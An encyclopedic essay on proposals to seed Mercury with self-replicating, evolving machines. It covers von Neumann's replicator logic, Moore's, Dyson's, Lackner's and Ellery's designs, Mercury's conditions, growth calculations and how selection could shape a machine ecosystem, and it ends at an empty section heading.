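# Self-replicating robot ecosystems on airless worlds, and whether to let them evolve

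## Self-replicating machines and the proposal to seed Mercury

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds working copies of itself from materials around it. The term also covers a colony of machines that can copy themselves only by working together. Nobody has yet built a replicator that starts from raw rock. The hardware is mostly at the stage of concepts and prototypes, according to the artificial-life researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, whose history of the idea opens with the chapter *Self-Reproducing Machines* (2020).

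Self-replicating machines appeal to space engineers because a single machine landed on an empty world could in principle grow into an industry. Most people who have proposed this want the copies to stay the same. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, instead suggested putting replicators on Mercury, the airless planet closest to the Sun, and letting them evolve.

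### The Mercury posts

The proposal, only a few sentences long, first appeared on 2 June 2000 in a mailing-list thread about alternatives to terraforming (remaking a planet to resemble Earth). Sandberg (2000) argued that the point of terraforming is to give life in its various forms more places to evolve. He thought humans would probably do better in O'Neill habitats, which are large rotating space stations. He called his aim ecopoiesis, which means founding an ecosystem on a lifeless world, whether or not people will live there. He added that he personally wanted to "technoform" Mercury by planting an ecology of replicating machines on it. His goal was the ecosystem itself, though people might visit.

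Another subscriber replied with a line recalled from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, roughly that Mercury could put off a shortage of minerals for a thousand years. In his answer, *Re: alternative to terraforming*, Sandberg wrote that this made the planet ideal for testing a "technobiosphere", a biosphere made of machines. He gave no other reason for choosing Mercury that day, and a line recalled from a novel is a weak one. He also said he would be satisfied with a few biospheres as strange as Earth's, with thinking life as a bonus.

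Sandberg returned to the idea three years later in *A vision* (2003), a longer piece that he says he wrote quickly early one morning, inspired by the vegetation outside. *A vision* describes a future solar system in which Mars has eagles, Europa's sea has transplanted deep-sea life and Mercury has machines. The machines mine the surface for metals and semiconductors and use them to build solar collectors. They are "deliberately designed to evolve", and they develop shapes that no human planner would have imagined. Some of their solutions prove useful elsewhere. Sandberg compares them to wood, a wonderful material that no engineer could have thought up on purpose.

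The essay also explains why anyone would have to build the first machines at all. Evolution cannot cross a wide gap of designs that do not work, Sandberg argued, so no lineage on Earth will ever evolve its way to survival on Mercury. Getting there takes foresight and technology. Once there, a manufactured ecosystem will change of its own accord and end up, in his phrase, "born rather than made". He counted the result as life, since he defined life as complex systems that replicate and evolve, whatever their material. (That such life has inherent worth is a further claim, and he made that one too.)

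The proposal changed slightly between 2000 and 2003. In 2000 Sandberg wanted to implant an ecology, which suggests landing several kinds of ready-made machine. In the 2003 version the machines would develop the ecology themselves, a much more demanding task.

These are short, informal mailing-list posts, and Sandberg gave no design, masses, growth rate, or explanation of how the machines would come to differ from one another. The posts are best read as a statement of an aim, and other sources are needed to explain how a machine could copy itself.

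### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first computers, worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. He started from the observation that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that makes another machine must contain a full description of the product, plus the equipment to act on that description, so complexity should fall at every step from maker to product. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long ages their descendants have become more complicated still.

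In lectures given in 1949 and published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann concluded that a machine needs a minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, to build others as complex as itself or more so. A machine with fewer parts can build only machines simpler than itself.

To show that this was possible, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of loose parts, including girders, muscle-like pullers, joiners, cutters, sensors and switches. The machine has three working units. A constructor, A, can build any machine from its description. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order. The fourth component is the description, called the instruction file here, which is a chain of parts that works like punched tape and serves as a genome. He wrote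 φ(X) for the description of a machine X.

The cleanest version of the cycle is the one he gave in 1948, and von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, set it out in this order:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the file and builds the body that the file describes.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the file without acting on anything in it.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new body and lets the whole thing go.

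The machine reproduces if the file describes A, B and C themselves. The parent is A + B + C together with φ(A + B + C), and the cycle produces a second, separate A + B + C with its own φ(A + B + C). None of the units could do this alone, since the constructor only builds, the copier only copies and the controller only switches.

In the 1949 lecture, the copier acts first and turns one file into two. The constructor uses up one of them while building, and the other goes with the offspring, which leaves the parent without a file. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that the copier must turn one file into three if the cycle is to end with two complete machines.

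The machine uses the same file in two ways, as instructions to follow and as material to copy. Taylor and Dorin point out in the chapter *From Idea to Reality* that this is how von Neumann escaped an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build the offspring's file as well as its body, the file would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain a description of itself, and so on. A copier can duplicate a file whatever it contains, so the file doesn't need to describe itself.

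In 1949, von Neumann gave a practical reason for having the machine copy itself from a chain of instructions instead of inspecting its own body. The parts of a body connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones have already been listed, while a chain can be read from beginning to end.

### What the next generation inherits

Offspring inherit a change only if it is written into the file. Von Neumann illustrated this by adding a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine. If the file describes A + B + C + D, every offspring comes with a D. On Mercury, D might be a solar collector of a particular shape.

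If a falling stone bends the parent's collector, the offspring still gets a straight one, because the constructor works from the file, which still describes a straight collector. Von Neumann did not spell out this case, but it follows directly from his scheme. He did consider a random change in the body of A, B or C, which usually leaves the machine unable to reproduce properly.

Suppose instead that one element changes in the part of the file that describes D. The parent's body stays the same, but the constructor reads the altered file and gives the offspring a different collector, D′. The copier gives the offspring a copy of the altered file, so the grandchildren will have D′ too. This is heritable variation, meaning differences between machines that pass to their copies. If the change is in the part that describes A, B or C, von Neumann expected the next generation to be sterile. A random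 change is therefore most probably fatal to the line, but some changes persist.

In a real machine, the separation between body and file would be slightly imperfect. A worn copier could write mistakes into the offspring's file, which healthy copiers would then reproduce faithfully. That wear matters only because it changes the file. A misaligned constructor might also build a misaligned offspring, and the fault could persist for some generations without being recorded in any file.

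Von Neumann wanted to find the requirements for evolution, and he cared about this more than his reputation as the inventor of self-copying machines suggests. He proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo heritable mutation, so that growing crystals, which also make more of themselves, would not count. The Binghamton University text *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stresses that he said openly that his design was not the simplest way to achieve copying alone.

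He also left out fuel, self-repair, and the manufacture of parts. His machine finds components such as switches ready-made, but there are none on Mercury. He intended to deal with energy later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts.

### Machines that live off raw materials

In the *Scientific American* article *Artificial Living Plants*, the mathematician Edward F. Moore (1956) proposed a seashore machine that would copy itself from raw materials instead of ready-made parts. It would draw elements from air, sea water and sand, refine them with energy from sunlight, make its own wires, gears and pipes, and assemble a duplicate. People would then harvest the machines, for instance for the magnesium in their frames. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this the first known proposal for a real-world use of self-replicating machines.

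Moore saw that the scheme depended on how quickly the machines doubled in number. Doubling in six months or a year would be a great success, but a machine that doubled no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment. He also saw that the machines had to be small or very thin, because the energy needed to make one grows with its volume while the sunlight it catches grows only with its area. That argument applies on any planet. He guessed that the project would cost $50 million to $75 million over five or ten years if the chemistry was simple, and hundreds of millions over decades if it was not.

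He wrote only briefly about evolution, saying that nobody understood theoretical genetics well enough to give a machine the ability to evolve and that mutation would be "a doubtful benefit" anyway. Exact copies seemed safer to him, at least at first, because machines that evolved might take on undesirable characteristics. He expected that even machines that could not evolve would need international controls, and that ecologists would worry about machines competing with natural plants for light.

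The physicist Freeman Dyson expanded on the idea in a 1970 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. In his first thought experiment, a rocket carries one replicator to Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. Its descendants include small solar sailboats that carry ice to Mars until rain falls there. In the second, a rock-eating machine spreads across Earth's deserts, builds itself mostly from silicon and aluminium, and supplies easily a hundred times as much electricity as the United States then generated. The law allows it to multiply on condition that each machine records the original landscape of its site and restores it on leaving. The third was an "egg machine" that a poor country could buy and watch grow into a complete set of basic industries, as long as people stayed out of the area while it grew. In 1979 Dyson added a version of Moore's plants that fills its tanks with fresh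 water from the sea and sails to a pumping station.

The machines in these stories all deliver ice, power, factories or water to customers, and they replicate to lower the cost of doing so. Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments* that Dyson himself remarked on the feeling of getting "something for nothing". Sandberg's machines also consume rock and run on sunlight, but they have no customers.

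### Factories, exact copies, varying copies and ecosystems

Writers on the subject slide easily between four different things, and arguments about one of them often do not carry over to the others.

An automated factory on Mercury that makes mining robots is a replicator only if its robots can build another factory. As Moore observed, a factory produces at a constant rate. If it makes a hundred robots a year, it will have made three thousand after thirty years.

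A replicator that makes exact copies grows exponentially. In Moore's example, the number of machines doubles every year, so one machine becomes more than a billion after thirty years. But the design does not improve as the population grows, and every machine shares any weakness in the first. Taylor and Dorin call the basic type a "standard-replicator" and a machine that also manufactures goods to order a "maker-replicator". They note in *Self-Reproducing Machines* that people who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a danger, because designers could lose control of machines that develop unexpected abilities.

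Taylor and Dorin call a replicator whose copies vary an "evo-replicator". Differences from wear, or from adjusting a drill to different rock, count as variation only if they reach the instruction file. When they do, and there is not enough sunlight or metal for every machine, natural selection follows without anyone arranging it. The economist Alfred Marshall described this in about 1867, some eighty years before von Neumann's scheme. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* reports that Marshall's imaginary machine makes others like itself with slight accidental differences, and those best suited to their surroundings find fuel most easily and last longest. Much of the wariness about the idea also predates von Neumann. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote in 1929 that people would not allow artificial life to evolve freely except in experiments.

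The biologist Richard Dawkins named three qualities that matter in anything that gets itself copied, which Freitas and Merkle list as fecundity, fidelity and longevity. Moore and Sandberg could agree on fecundity and longevity, but Moore wanted perfect fidelity, while Sandberg needs it to be slightly imperfect.

A machine ecosystem consists of several kinds of replicator that live off a shared environment and off one another's products, waste or wrecks. Each kind has its own set of instructions and can multiply at the expense of the others. A single replicator made of many different machines can look similar. Taylor and Dorin ask whether a large group of machines could together build a copy of every member, and Dyson, in 1979, wanted a mechanical "germ cell" whose descendants would be of many kinds and work together. Either of these could fill a crater with diggers, smelters and carriers,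 but if all the machines reproduce together from one shared set of instructions, they are more like a body or a beehive than an ecosystem.

An ecosystem of self-replicating machines need not evolve. An engineer could land two kinds of machine, a miner and a scavenger that feeds on broken-down miners, and have both copy themselves without error. A single lineage whose copies vary could also improve for ages without splitting into different kinds. Sandberg's 2003 proposal requires copies that vary, and it requires this variation to produce the different kinds of machine that make up the ecosystem.

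### Mercury as raw material

In the same post that called Mercury ideal for a technobiosphere, Sandberg noted with a smiley that "Robert" probably wanted it too, for "Matrioshka brains". He gave no surname, but he almost certainly meant Robert Bradbury, who coined the term for nested shells of computers that surround a star and run on its light. The shells would need a planet's worth of material, and Mercury is close to the Sun. This project would also rely on replicators to do the digging, since only a population that keeps doubling could take a planet apart in a reasonable time.

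At first the two projects need the same machine, one that mines rock, refines metal, collects sunlight and builds more of itself. They differ over von Neumann's D. For the shell builders, D is a launcher that throws metal into space. The launcher is the whole purpose of their project, but it doesn't help the machine reproduce. A variant whose file has lost the launcher can put all its resources into copying itself, so it will outbreed its neighbours.

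The advantage of a variant that doesn't launch metal depends on how much effort launching takes. Suppose it takes a tenth of each machine's effort. The variant then doubles ten times while the others double nine times, so after forty doublings it has gained on them only about sixteenfold. If it started as one machine in a billion, the shell builders might finish before they noticed it. If launching takes half of each machine's effort, the variant doubles forty times while the others double twenty times, and it gains on them about a millionfold. As it takes over, the metal stops arriving and the planet fills with machines that only make more machines. Dyson's rule that every rock-eater must restore the landscape could be lost in the same way, because losing the rule would not slow a machine's replication.

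Evolution would therefore be a fault in machines meant to dismantle a planet, and the shell builders would have good reason to insist on exact copies. In the ecosystem Sandberg wanted, the variant without a launcher would be a new kind of machine, perhaps the first that nobody designed. This contrast did not come up in the exchange of 2000. Sandberg did not object to dismantling planets in general, and in *A vision* whole planets in other solar systems become shells of computing nodes. But Mercury can serve only one of the two purposes, because building the shell would use up the ground that the ecosystem lives on.

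## Building machines from rock and sunlight on Mercury

Whether the aim is an ecosystem or a shell of computers, the first machine has to work on Mercury's surface, where nobody has yet landed a working machine. The main attraction is sunlight. At Mercury's average distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, more than six times what reaches Earth. The orbit is far from circular, so the figure varies between roughly 6,300 and 14,400 watts. Mercury has almost no atmosphere, so clouds and dust storms never dim the light.

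A day on Mercury lasts 176 Earth days from one noon to the next, because the planet turns on its axis once every 58.6 Earth days and goes round the Sun once every 88. A machine that stays in one place has about 88 Earth days of light and then 88 of darkness. The ground reaches 427 °C by day and falls to −173 °C at night, according to Starlust's 2026 news report *New rover concept would traverse Mercury by following its terminator line*. The daytime temperature is high enough to melt lead and zinc.

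Without air, a hot machine can lose heat only by radiating it or passing it into the ground, and ordinary lubricants evaporate. But nothing rusts, and any process that needs a vacuum already has one. Mercury's magnetic field keeps the worst of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, off the surface. However, the wind is denser this close to the Sun. *Marking one year until BepiColombo reaches Mercury*, by the European Space Agency (ESA), describes how the field's protective bubble changes size and shape with the Sun's activity, so electronics on the ground could not count on steady protection.

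NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft orbited Mercury from 2011 to 2015 and measured the make-up of the surface with X-ray and gamma-ray instruments. The rock is rich in silicon and magnesium but contains only about 2 per cent iron by weight and less than 1 per cent titanium. Sulphur reaches about 4 per cent in places, far more than in most rocks on Earth or the Moon. The surface also contains a few per cent sodium, and the darkest ground seems to hold a few per cent carbon as graphite.

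Mercury's surface has little iron because most of the planet's metal lies in the core, hundreds of kilometres down. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the whole planet at about 70 per cent metal and 30 per cent silicate. They warn that the first solar collectors built there might have to use less iron than later ones.

Better measurements should come from BepiColombo, a joint European and Japanese mission that entered orbit on schedule on 21 November 2026. According to ESA's *Latest updates* (2026), a software fault ended the engine burn early, leaving the spacecraft in safe mode and in a 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one. Two days later, ESA still expected its two orbiters to separate on 9–10 December and begin their science in April 2027, with no extra burns. The mission team had not yet reported any findings from orbit, so for now designers have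 to rely on MESSENGER's chemical data.

### Where to put the machines

The Starlust report describes a rover, proposed by Marisa Murillo and Paul Lucey of the University of Hawai'i, that would avoid both extremes of temperature by following the terminator, the line between day and night. At the equator this line moves at an average of 3.6 kilometres an hour, rising to about 6 when Mercury is farthest from the Sun. Starlust gives the rover a speed of about 6 kilometres an hour, so it could just keep up. The line moves more slowly nearer the poles, averaging only about 0.6 kilometres an hour at 80 degrees latitude.

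The Sun sits on the horizon at the terminator, so an upright panel facing it would continuously collect the full 9,000 watts per square metre. A panel lying flat at the equator averages about 2,900 watts per square metre, the full strength divided by π, because the Sun is low for part of the day and absent at night.

But a replicator, unlike a rover that measures rocks as it travels, would have to take its whole industry along. Its mine would be fixed in place, and a furnace full of molten metal or a half-built copy would be hard to move across craters. A colony that stopped for ten days would end up about 20 degrees of longitude out of position, with the Sun either well above or well below the horizon.

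Near the poles, machines could get mild sunlight without driving to follow it. Mercury's axis is almost upright, so high ground there has the Sun low on the horizon for most of the long day, while some crater floors are always in shadow. Scientists think these craters hold water ice, which would supply oxygen and the hydrogen that most schemes for refining rock need. A sunlit ridge beside an icy crater is probably the best site on the planet for a first machine. But the land within ten degrees of the two poles makes up only about 1.5 per cent of the surface. Sandberg's machines could start there, but an ecosystem that spread over the planet would have to move beyond the polar regions.

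Anywhere else, a machine has to survive the night. The most detailed recent design is a lunar machine by Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University. His *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) suggests storing energy in flywheels to get through the Moon's two-week night. Mercury's night is six times as long, and it might be simpler for a machine there to shut down at dusk and start again at dawn. It could keep its electronics underground, where the temperature hardly changes. But its joints, welds and panels would still go through a 600 °C swing every solar day, and the whole machine would have to restart with nobody there to help.

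### Closure

Closure is the share of a replicator's needs that it can supply itself, and a machine with full closure imports nothing. Engineers consider closure separately for matter, parts, energy and information, because a design can do well on one and badly on another.

Closure in matter means that every element in the machine, and every chemical its processes use up, comes from the ground around it. Closure in parts is harder, because the machine must make all its own components, the tools that make those components, and the tools that make those tools. Closure in energy means that the machine collects enough energy to run itself and build a copy before it wears out.

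Information closure requires the instruction file and also the information needed to find ore, inspect finished work, and adjust a part that comes out slightly wrong. Engineers on Earth could help the first few machines, but Ellery points out that a fast-growing population would soon be too large for people to supervise. Signals between Earth and Mercury also take between 4 and 12 minutes each way.

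Ellery's cost figures show how much the last one per cent matters. He assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-tonne "seed factory" costs $2 billion to deliver. If it becomes a million factories, the launch cost falls to $2 per kilogram of factory, provided the copies import nothing. If one per cent of each copy has to come from Earth, every kilogram of machine carries $20,000 of freight, however many machines there are. The imported share would have to drop to about one part in a million to bring freight down to $2 per kilogram.

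Imports also prevent exponential growth. If rockets bring enough special parts for ten machines a year, the colony gains ten machines a year, whether it already has a hundred or a million.

Electronics are the hardest parts for a self-replicating machine to make, because a machine that ran on chips would also have to copy the foundry that produces them. Ellery estimates that a modern chip foundry costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes, with a large stock of reagents.

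Bearings are simpler but also difficult to make, because they have to be smoother and harder than most of the machine around them. A lathe with a worn bearing will make a poor bearing for the next lathe. The coarse plastic layers in Ellery's first printed motor caused so much friction that he switched to aluminium and steel for the next one.

Rare elements are a problem because they require so much digging. Ellery needs tungsten for hot filaments and cutting tools, but it makes up only about 0.3 parts per million of the rock in the lunar highlands, so one kilogram takes more than 3,000 tonnes of rock. To deal with all of these difficulties, Ellery uses fewer kinds of materials, parts and processes, and accepts that the machine will be worse.

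### The lunar factory, the auxons and Metzger's stages

NASA sponsored the first detailed engineering study in 1980. Its design was a lunar factory with separate sectors for different kinds of work. The factory would land as a 100-ton seed and copy itself in a year, according to Freitas and Merkle. More than four decades later, nobody has built one. Robert Freitas, who co-edited the study, set out what would make such a design credible: development had to cost a tiny fraction of the gross national product, the mission had to use launch facilities that would exist within two or three decades, and the designers had to deal with reliability and repair.

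If every factory built one copy of itself a year, a single factory would become a million in about twenty years. Freitas and Merkle doubt that anyone would pay for this, because an investor would have to employ skilled remote operators for years with no product to sell, and would end up with a nearly obsolete factory. This is a serious problem for a business but matters little for Sandberg's plan, which was never meant to make money, though somebody would still have to pay for the seed.

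In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for deserts on Earth that replaced the single large factory with a colony of small specialised robots called auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". Some dig up soil, others carry it to electric ovens, and others turn the products into machine parts and solar panels and assemble them. Freitas and Merkle describe robots 10 to 30 centimetres long, about one for every 10 square metres, which run on a grid of electrified ceramic track. No single auxon can copy itself, but the colony as a whole can, and it doubles every three to six months.

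The cleverest part is the chemistry. Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid anything rare, so they built the system from the ten commonest elements in desert soil. Thomas Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, an article for *Discover* magazine based on interviews with the two men, describes the cycle:

1. Hot silicon pulls oxygen away from the iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium in the soil, which leaves the metals free and turns the silicon into quartz.
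2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, which gives back the silicon and produces carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees the aluminium.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give carbon and water.
4. Electricity splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the cycle can start again.

The process runs on sunlight and in principle recovers the silicon, carbon and hydrogen. But the ovens run at up to 2,300 °C, and Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen would leak badly at such temperatures. A colony on Earth can replace lost carbon from the air, while hydrogen lost on Mercury would escape into space and have to be replaced from polar ice.

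Freitas and Merkle's more basic complaint is that Lackner and Wendt list the elements in the soil but not those in an auxon, or in the furnaces, sensors and chip-making plant the colony depends on. Nobody can check closure in matter without both lists. The chip plant alone might be larger than the rest of the colony.

The auxons also show how sensitive these forecasts are to the doubling time. A colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, would cover about 5,600 square kilometres in ten years. That is smaller than Delaware, although Bass writes that such a colony could cover North America in that time. To do so, it would need a doubling time of less than four months, which is a little over two months shorter but still within Lackner and Wendt's range.

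Both designs need a machine that can copy itself from the day it lands. In 2013, Philip Metzger and three colleagues proposed a more gradual start, again for the Moon. Their first machines are crude and operated from Earth. They make only simple, heavy parts, and rockets deliver the complicated ones. Each generation builds better equipment than the last and imports a smaller share, until the industry supplies all its own needs. Metzger's group estimated that this could take as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment over about twenty years.

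Mercury is a poor place for this approach. An operator on Earth can steer a lunar machine with a delay of under three seconds, and a forgotten part can follow within days, whereas BepiColombo took eight years to reach Mercury. It would make more sense to complete Metzger's stages on the Moon, redesign the finished replicator for Mercury's rock, and send only that.

### Ellery's motors and vacuum tubes

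Ellery starts with the RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts. It cannot make its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and it cannot assemble itself. Ellery argues that a machine that can print a complete motor with its controls can print almost any machine, because a lathe, a drill, a pump, a rover, a robot arm and the printer itself are all motors in different arrangements.

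Ellery avoids the need for a chip foundry by using vacuum tubes, in which a heated filament sends electrons across an empty gap. A tube needs only a few materials, chiefly tungsten, nickel, glass or ceramic, and kovar (an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt) for the wires. Tubes withstand radiation better than chips do, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years. Their filaments normally work at 800 to 1,200 °C, so tubes might withstand Mercury's daytime heat better than silicon would, though Ellery chose them for the Moon.

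They are also bulky. Ellery and Eiben note in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019) that even a modest processor has 2,200 logic gates and a modern computer has about 500 million. Their machine therefore has no general-purpose computer. It stores programs in magnetic core memory, a grid of small magnetic rings that each hold one bit. The printer reads a program and prints a circuit of artificial neurons that does only that program's job.

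If the instruction file is stored in the same kind of memory, a one-megabyte file would need about eight million rings, which the machine would have to make and thread again for each copy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a replicator's data would weigh no more than a few grams, because they assume storage about as dense as DNA. Their estimate is based on what physics allows, whereas Ellery considers what a robot could make from moon rock.

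For power, Ellery uses lenses or mirrors to focus sunlight into a furnace. Much of the work is melting and baking, which uses the heat directly. Some of the heat goes to cathodes that produce electricity at about 10 per cent efficiency. He rejects ordinary solar cells because the simple silicon ones that a lunar machine could make would convert only 1 to 5 per cent of the light.

Iron, the main structural metal, comes from heating ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium, with hydrogen. Nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium come from the buried remains of metal asteroids. Carbon is so scarce on the Moon that Ellery reserves plastic for insulation. Sodium and chlorine have to come from Earth. He welcomes this dependence because people could withhold both elements to stop the machines from multiplying.

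Ellery's group has built some of this. By 2016 it had made a motor driven by wires that shrink when heated, which turned only about once a second, and had printed steel layers for the core of a conventional motor. A year later, *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* described motors with printed cores of plastic and iron particles, and a flat "pancake" motor with printed coils. People still had to assemble them by hand. A two-neuron circuit steered a small robot around obstacles on a desktop, but the group had not printed the circuit.

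In that paper Ellery expected a working prototype within six years. Five years later, in 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* reported that the group had still not printed any active computing device, so the electronics are far behind the motor. Ellery had also counted on a NASA mission, Resource Prospector, to test the extraction of water and oxygen on the Moon, but NASA cancelled it in 2018. Nobody has joined mining, refining, printing and assembly into one working loop.

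The design would also need changes to work on Mercury. The surface has so little iron and titanium that there can't be much ilmenite. A process in Ellery and Eiben's newer scheme would suit Mercury better. It uses a graphite electrode in a bath of molten calcium chloride to strip the oxygen from almost any metal oxide. On Mercury it could produce magnesium, aluminium and silicon, and the graphite might be available on the surface. Magnesium melts at 650 °C and softens well below that temperature, so machines with magnesium frames would do better near the poles. Sodium would be easy for the machines to find, so it would be hard to control them by withholding it.

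### Armstrong and Sandberg's growth model

Ten years after *A vision*, Sandberg returned to Mercury with his colleague Stuart Armstrong, this time to take it apart. Their plan turns the planet into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and they credit Bradbury's unpublished work on dismantling planets as the inspiration. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

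- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that falls on them as useful energy.
- The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material off the planet.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

Each new collector supplies energy to lift more material, which becomes more collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet's mass is removed in the last four years.

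A rough calculation for the first cycle shows why the project grows so fast. One square kilometre of panels produces about 3 billion watts, a tenth of which is available for launching material. Launching a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the launchers send up about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that mass becomes collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre. The collector area therefore grows from one square kilometre to nearly 700 in the first cycle, and six such multiplications are enough to surround the Sun.

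The model reaches this enormous growth rate by counting only the collectors. The diggers, launchers and factories would also have to multiply several hundredfold every five years, but the model has no term for building them. Armstrong and Sandberg anticipate such objections, arguing that the details matter little because any such feedback loop finishes in a few cycles. They are right that the growth would be exponential, but the number of cycles depends heavily on how much each one adds. If a shortage of machinery limited the collectors to tripling every five years, the same project would take about 175 years.

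They count self-replicators among the technologies humans could plausibly have within the next few millennia, but they do not claim that any of this is close.

### An illustrative calculation

A population of machines on the surface grows differently from a swarm of collectors, because each machine has to supply everything needed for a complete copy of itself. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any real design.

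If a machine weighs 10 tonnes, and mining, refining, shaping and assembly use 100 million joules for each kilogram of finished machine, a copy needs a trillion joules. If the parent has 100 square metres of flat panels that turn 20 per cent of the light into electricity, average sunlight of 2,900 watts per square metre gives it 58,000 watts. At that power, making one copy takes about 17 million seconds, or 200 Earth days, which is a little longer than one of Mercury's solar days.

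Now suppose that every machine makes two copies and survives. Each generation then takes 400 days and triples the population. In general, if each machine makes r copies per generation, one machine becomes

P = (1 + r)ᵐ

machines after m generations. With r = 2 and m = 13, this gives 3¹³, or 1,594,323, the same figure that Ellery gives in his 2016 paper. At 400 days a generation it would take about 14 years.

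Ellery and Eiben instead sum (1 + r)ⁱ over every generation i from 1 to m, which gives about 2.4 million for the same r and m. But each generation's total already includes the machines that survive from earlier generations, so the sum counts those machines repeatedly. The smaller figure is the correct one for the number of machines that exist at the end.

After 25 generations, or about 27 years, there would be roughly 850 billion machines. Each would have 88 square metres of Mercury's surface, less than the area of its own panels. Light and space would run out long before ordinary rock did, because the machines together would weigh only as much as a layer of rock about 4 centimetres thick covering the planet.

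### Why real copying would be slower

The 200 days is only the time needed to collect the energy. It assumes that the machine uses no energy to run itself, get through the night or drive to fresh ore, and that its panels work at 20 per cent efficiency in fierce heat. At the 10 per cent that Ellery expects from his hot cathodes, a copy would take 400 days, and at the 2 per cent typical of crude silicon cells, five and a half years. Using the furnace's heat directly would recover some of the added time.

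Even with plenty of energy, making thousands of parts one after another takes time. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 living species and nine artificial systems, some real and some proposed. The trend is t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^¼, with t in seconds and M in kilograms. For a 10-tonne machine, it gives 5.6 years per copy, about ten times the figure in the example. The trend is only a rough guide, since most of the data points are organisms, and NASA's planners expected their factory to copy itself about ten times faster than the trend predicts. But that factory has never been built, and designers tend to be optimistic about untested machines.

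Breakdowns compound, so they greatly slow growth. If a fifth of all machines fail in every generation, the population multiplies by 2.4 each time instead of 3. After 13 generations there are about 88,000 machines instead of 1.6 million. The wrecks also tie up metal until something recycles them.

Rare elements could slow replication further. If each machine needed one kilogram of tungsten, and Mercury's rock held as little of it as the lunar highlands (nobody has measured this), the machine would have to process more than 3,000 tonnes of rock. Melting that much rock would take about five times the whole energy budget. On a crowded planet, the machine would also have to dig more than ten metres deep across its own 88 square metres. The machines would need rich deposits, as Ellery's do, or a design that used only grams of tungsten.

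Distance also limits growth. Machines in the middle of a colony soon have no room for offspring, so only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. Freitas and Merkle conclude that growth on a planet's surface is exponential for only a few generations, after which the population grows roughly with the square of the number of generations. If each generation in the example settled one kilometre beyond the last, a colony would need more than 8,000 years to reach the far side of Mercury. To fill the planet in 25 generations, the machines at the edge would have to send their offspring about 300 kilometres each time, over ground that no parent had surveyed.

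## How a population of copies becomes an evolving ecosystem

The first machines on Mercury would have no competitors, because every copy could settle on unoccupied ground and collect sunlight that no other machine could have used.

Growth stops when a resource runs short. In the illustrative example, ground runs out after about 25 generations, with roughly 850 billion machines on the planet. From then on, a machine can place a copy only where another machine has died. If machines last ten years on average, each has time to build 18 copies, but a full planet has room for only one of them on average.

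The traits that help a machine depend on which resource is scarce. If ground is scarce, a machine gains by having a copy ready to take a neighbour's place when it breaks down, or by lasting longer itself. If light is scarce, it gains by being tall. At 80 degrees latitude the Sun never climbs more than about 10 degrees above the horizon, so a panel two metres high casts a shadow 11 metres long even at noon, and a machine on a taller frame takes light from the machines behind it. A scarce metal such as tungsten builds up in the machines, and once they have mined out the rich deposits, most of the tungsten within a machine's reach is inside its neighbours.

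Crowding changes the machines' design only if the machines differ. In a population of identical machines, deaths would still match births, but luck would decide which machines left copies.

### Designed roles and selected roles

An engineer could plan an ecosystem in advance and choose its roles, such as collectors that supply power, miners that dig, refiners that make metal and scavengers that clear up wrecks. Silvano Colombano, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, organised a workshop on this idea in 2002 under the name Robosphere. Freitas and Merkle report that he wanted robot "species" to keep working on other planets for long periods by exchanging matter, energy and information. The participants discussed specialised roles, mutual repair and recycling.

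Roles can also arise by selection. Suppose the 10-tonne machine in the example includes a 3-tonne furnace. A variant without the furnace has only 7 tonnes to build, so it can copy itself in 140 days instead of 200, as long as a neighbour supplies it with refined metal. The variant is a trading partner if it supplies ore or power in return, and a parasite if it takes the metal and gives nothing back.

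A planned ecosystem would face the same pressure as soon as its files began to vary. A miner that gives away its ore leaves fewer copies than a miner that keeps it. The planned roles would last only where both sides of an exchange make more copies than they would alone.

### Sandberg's colony in the regolith

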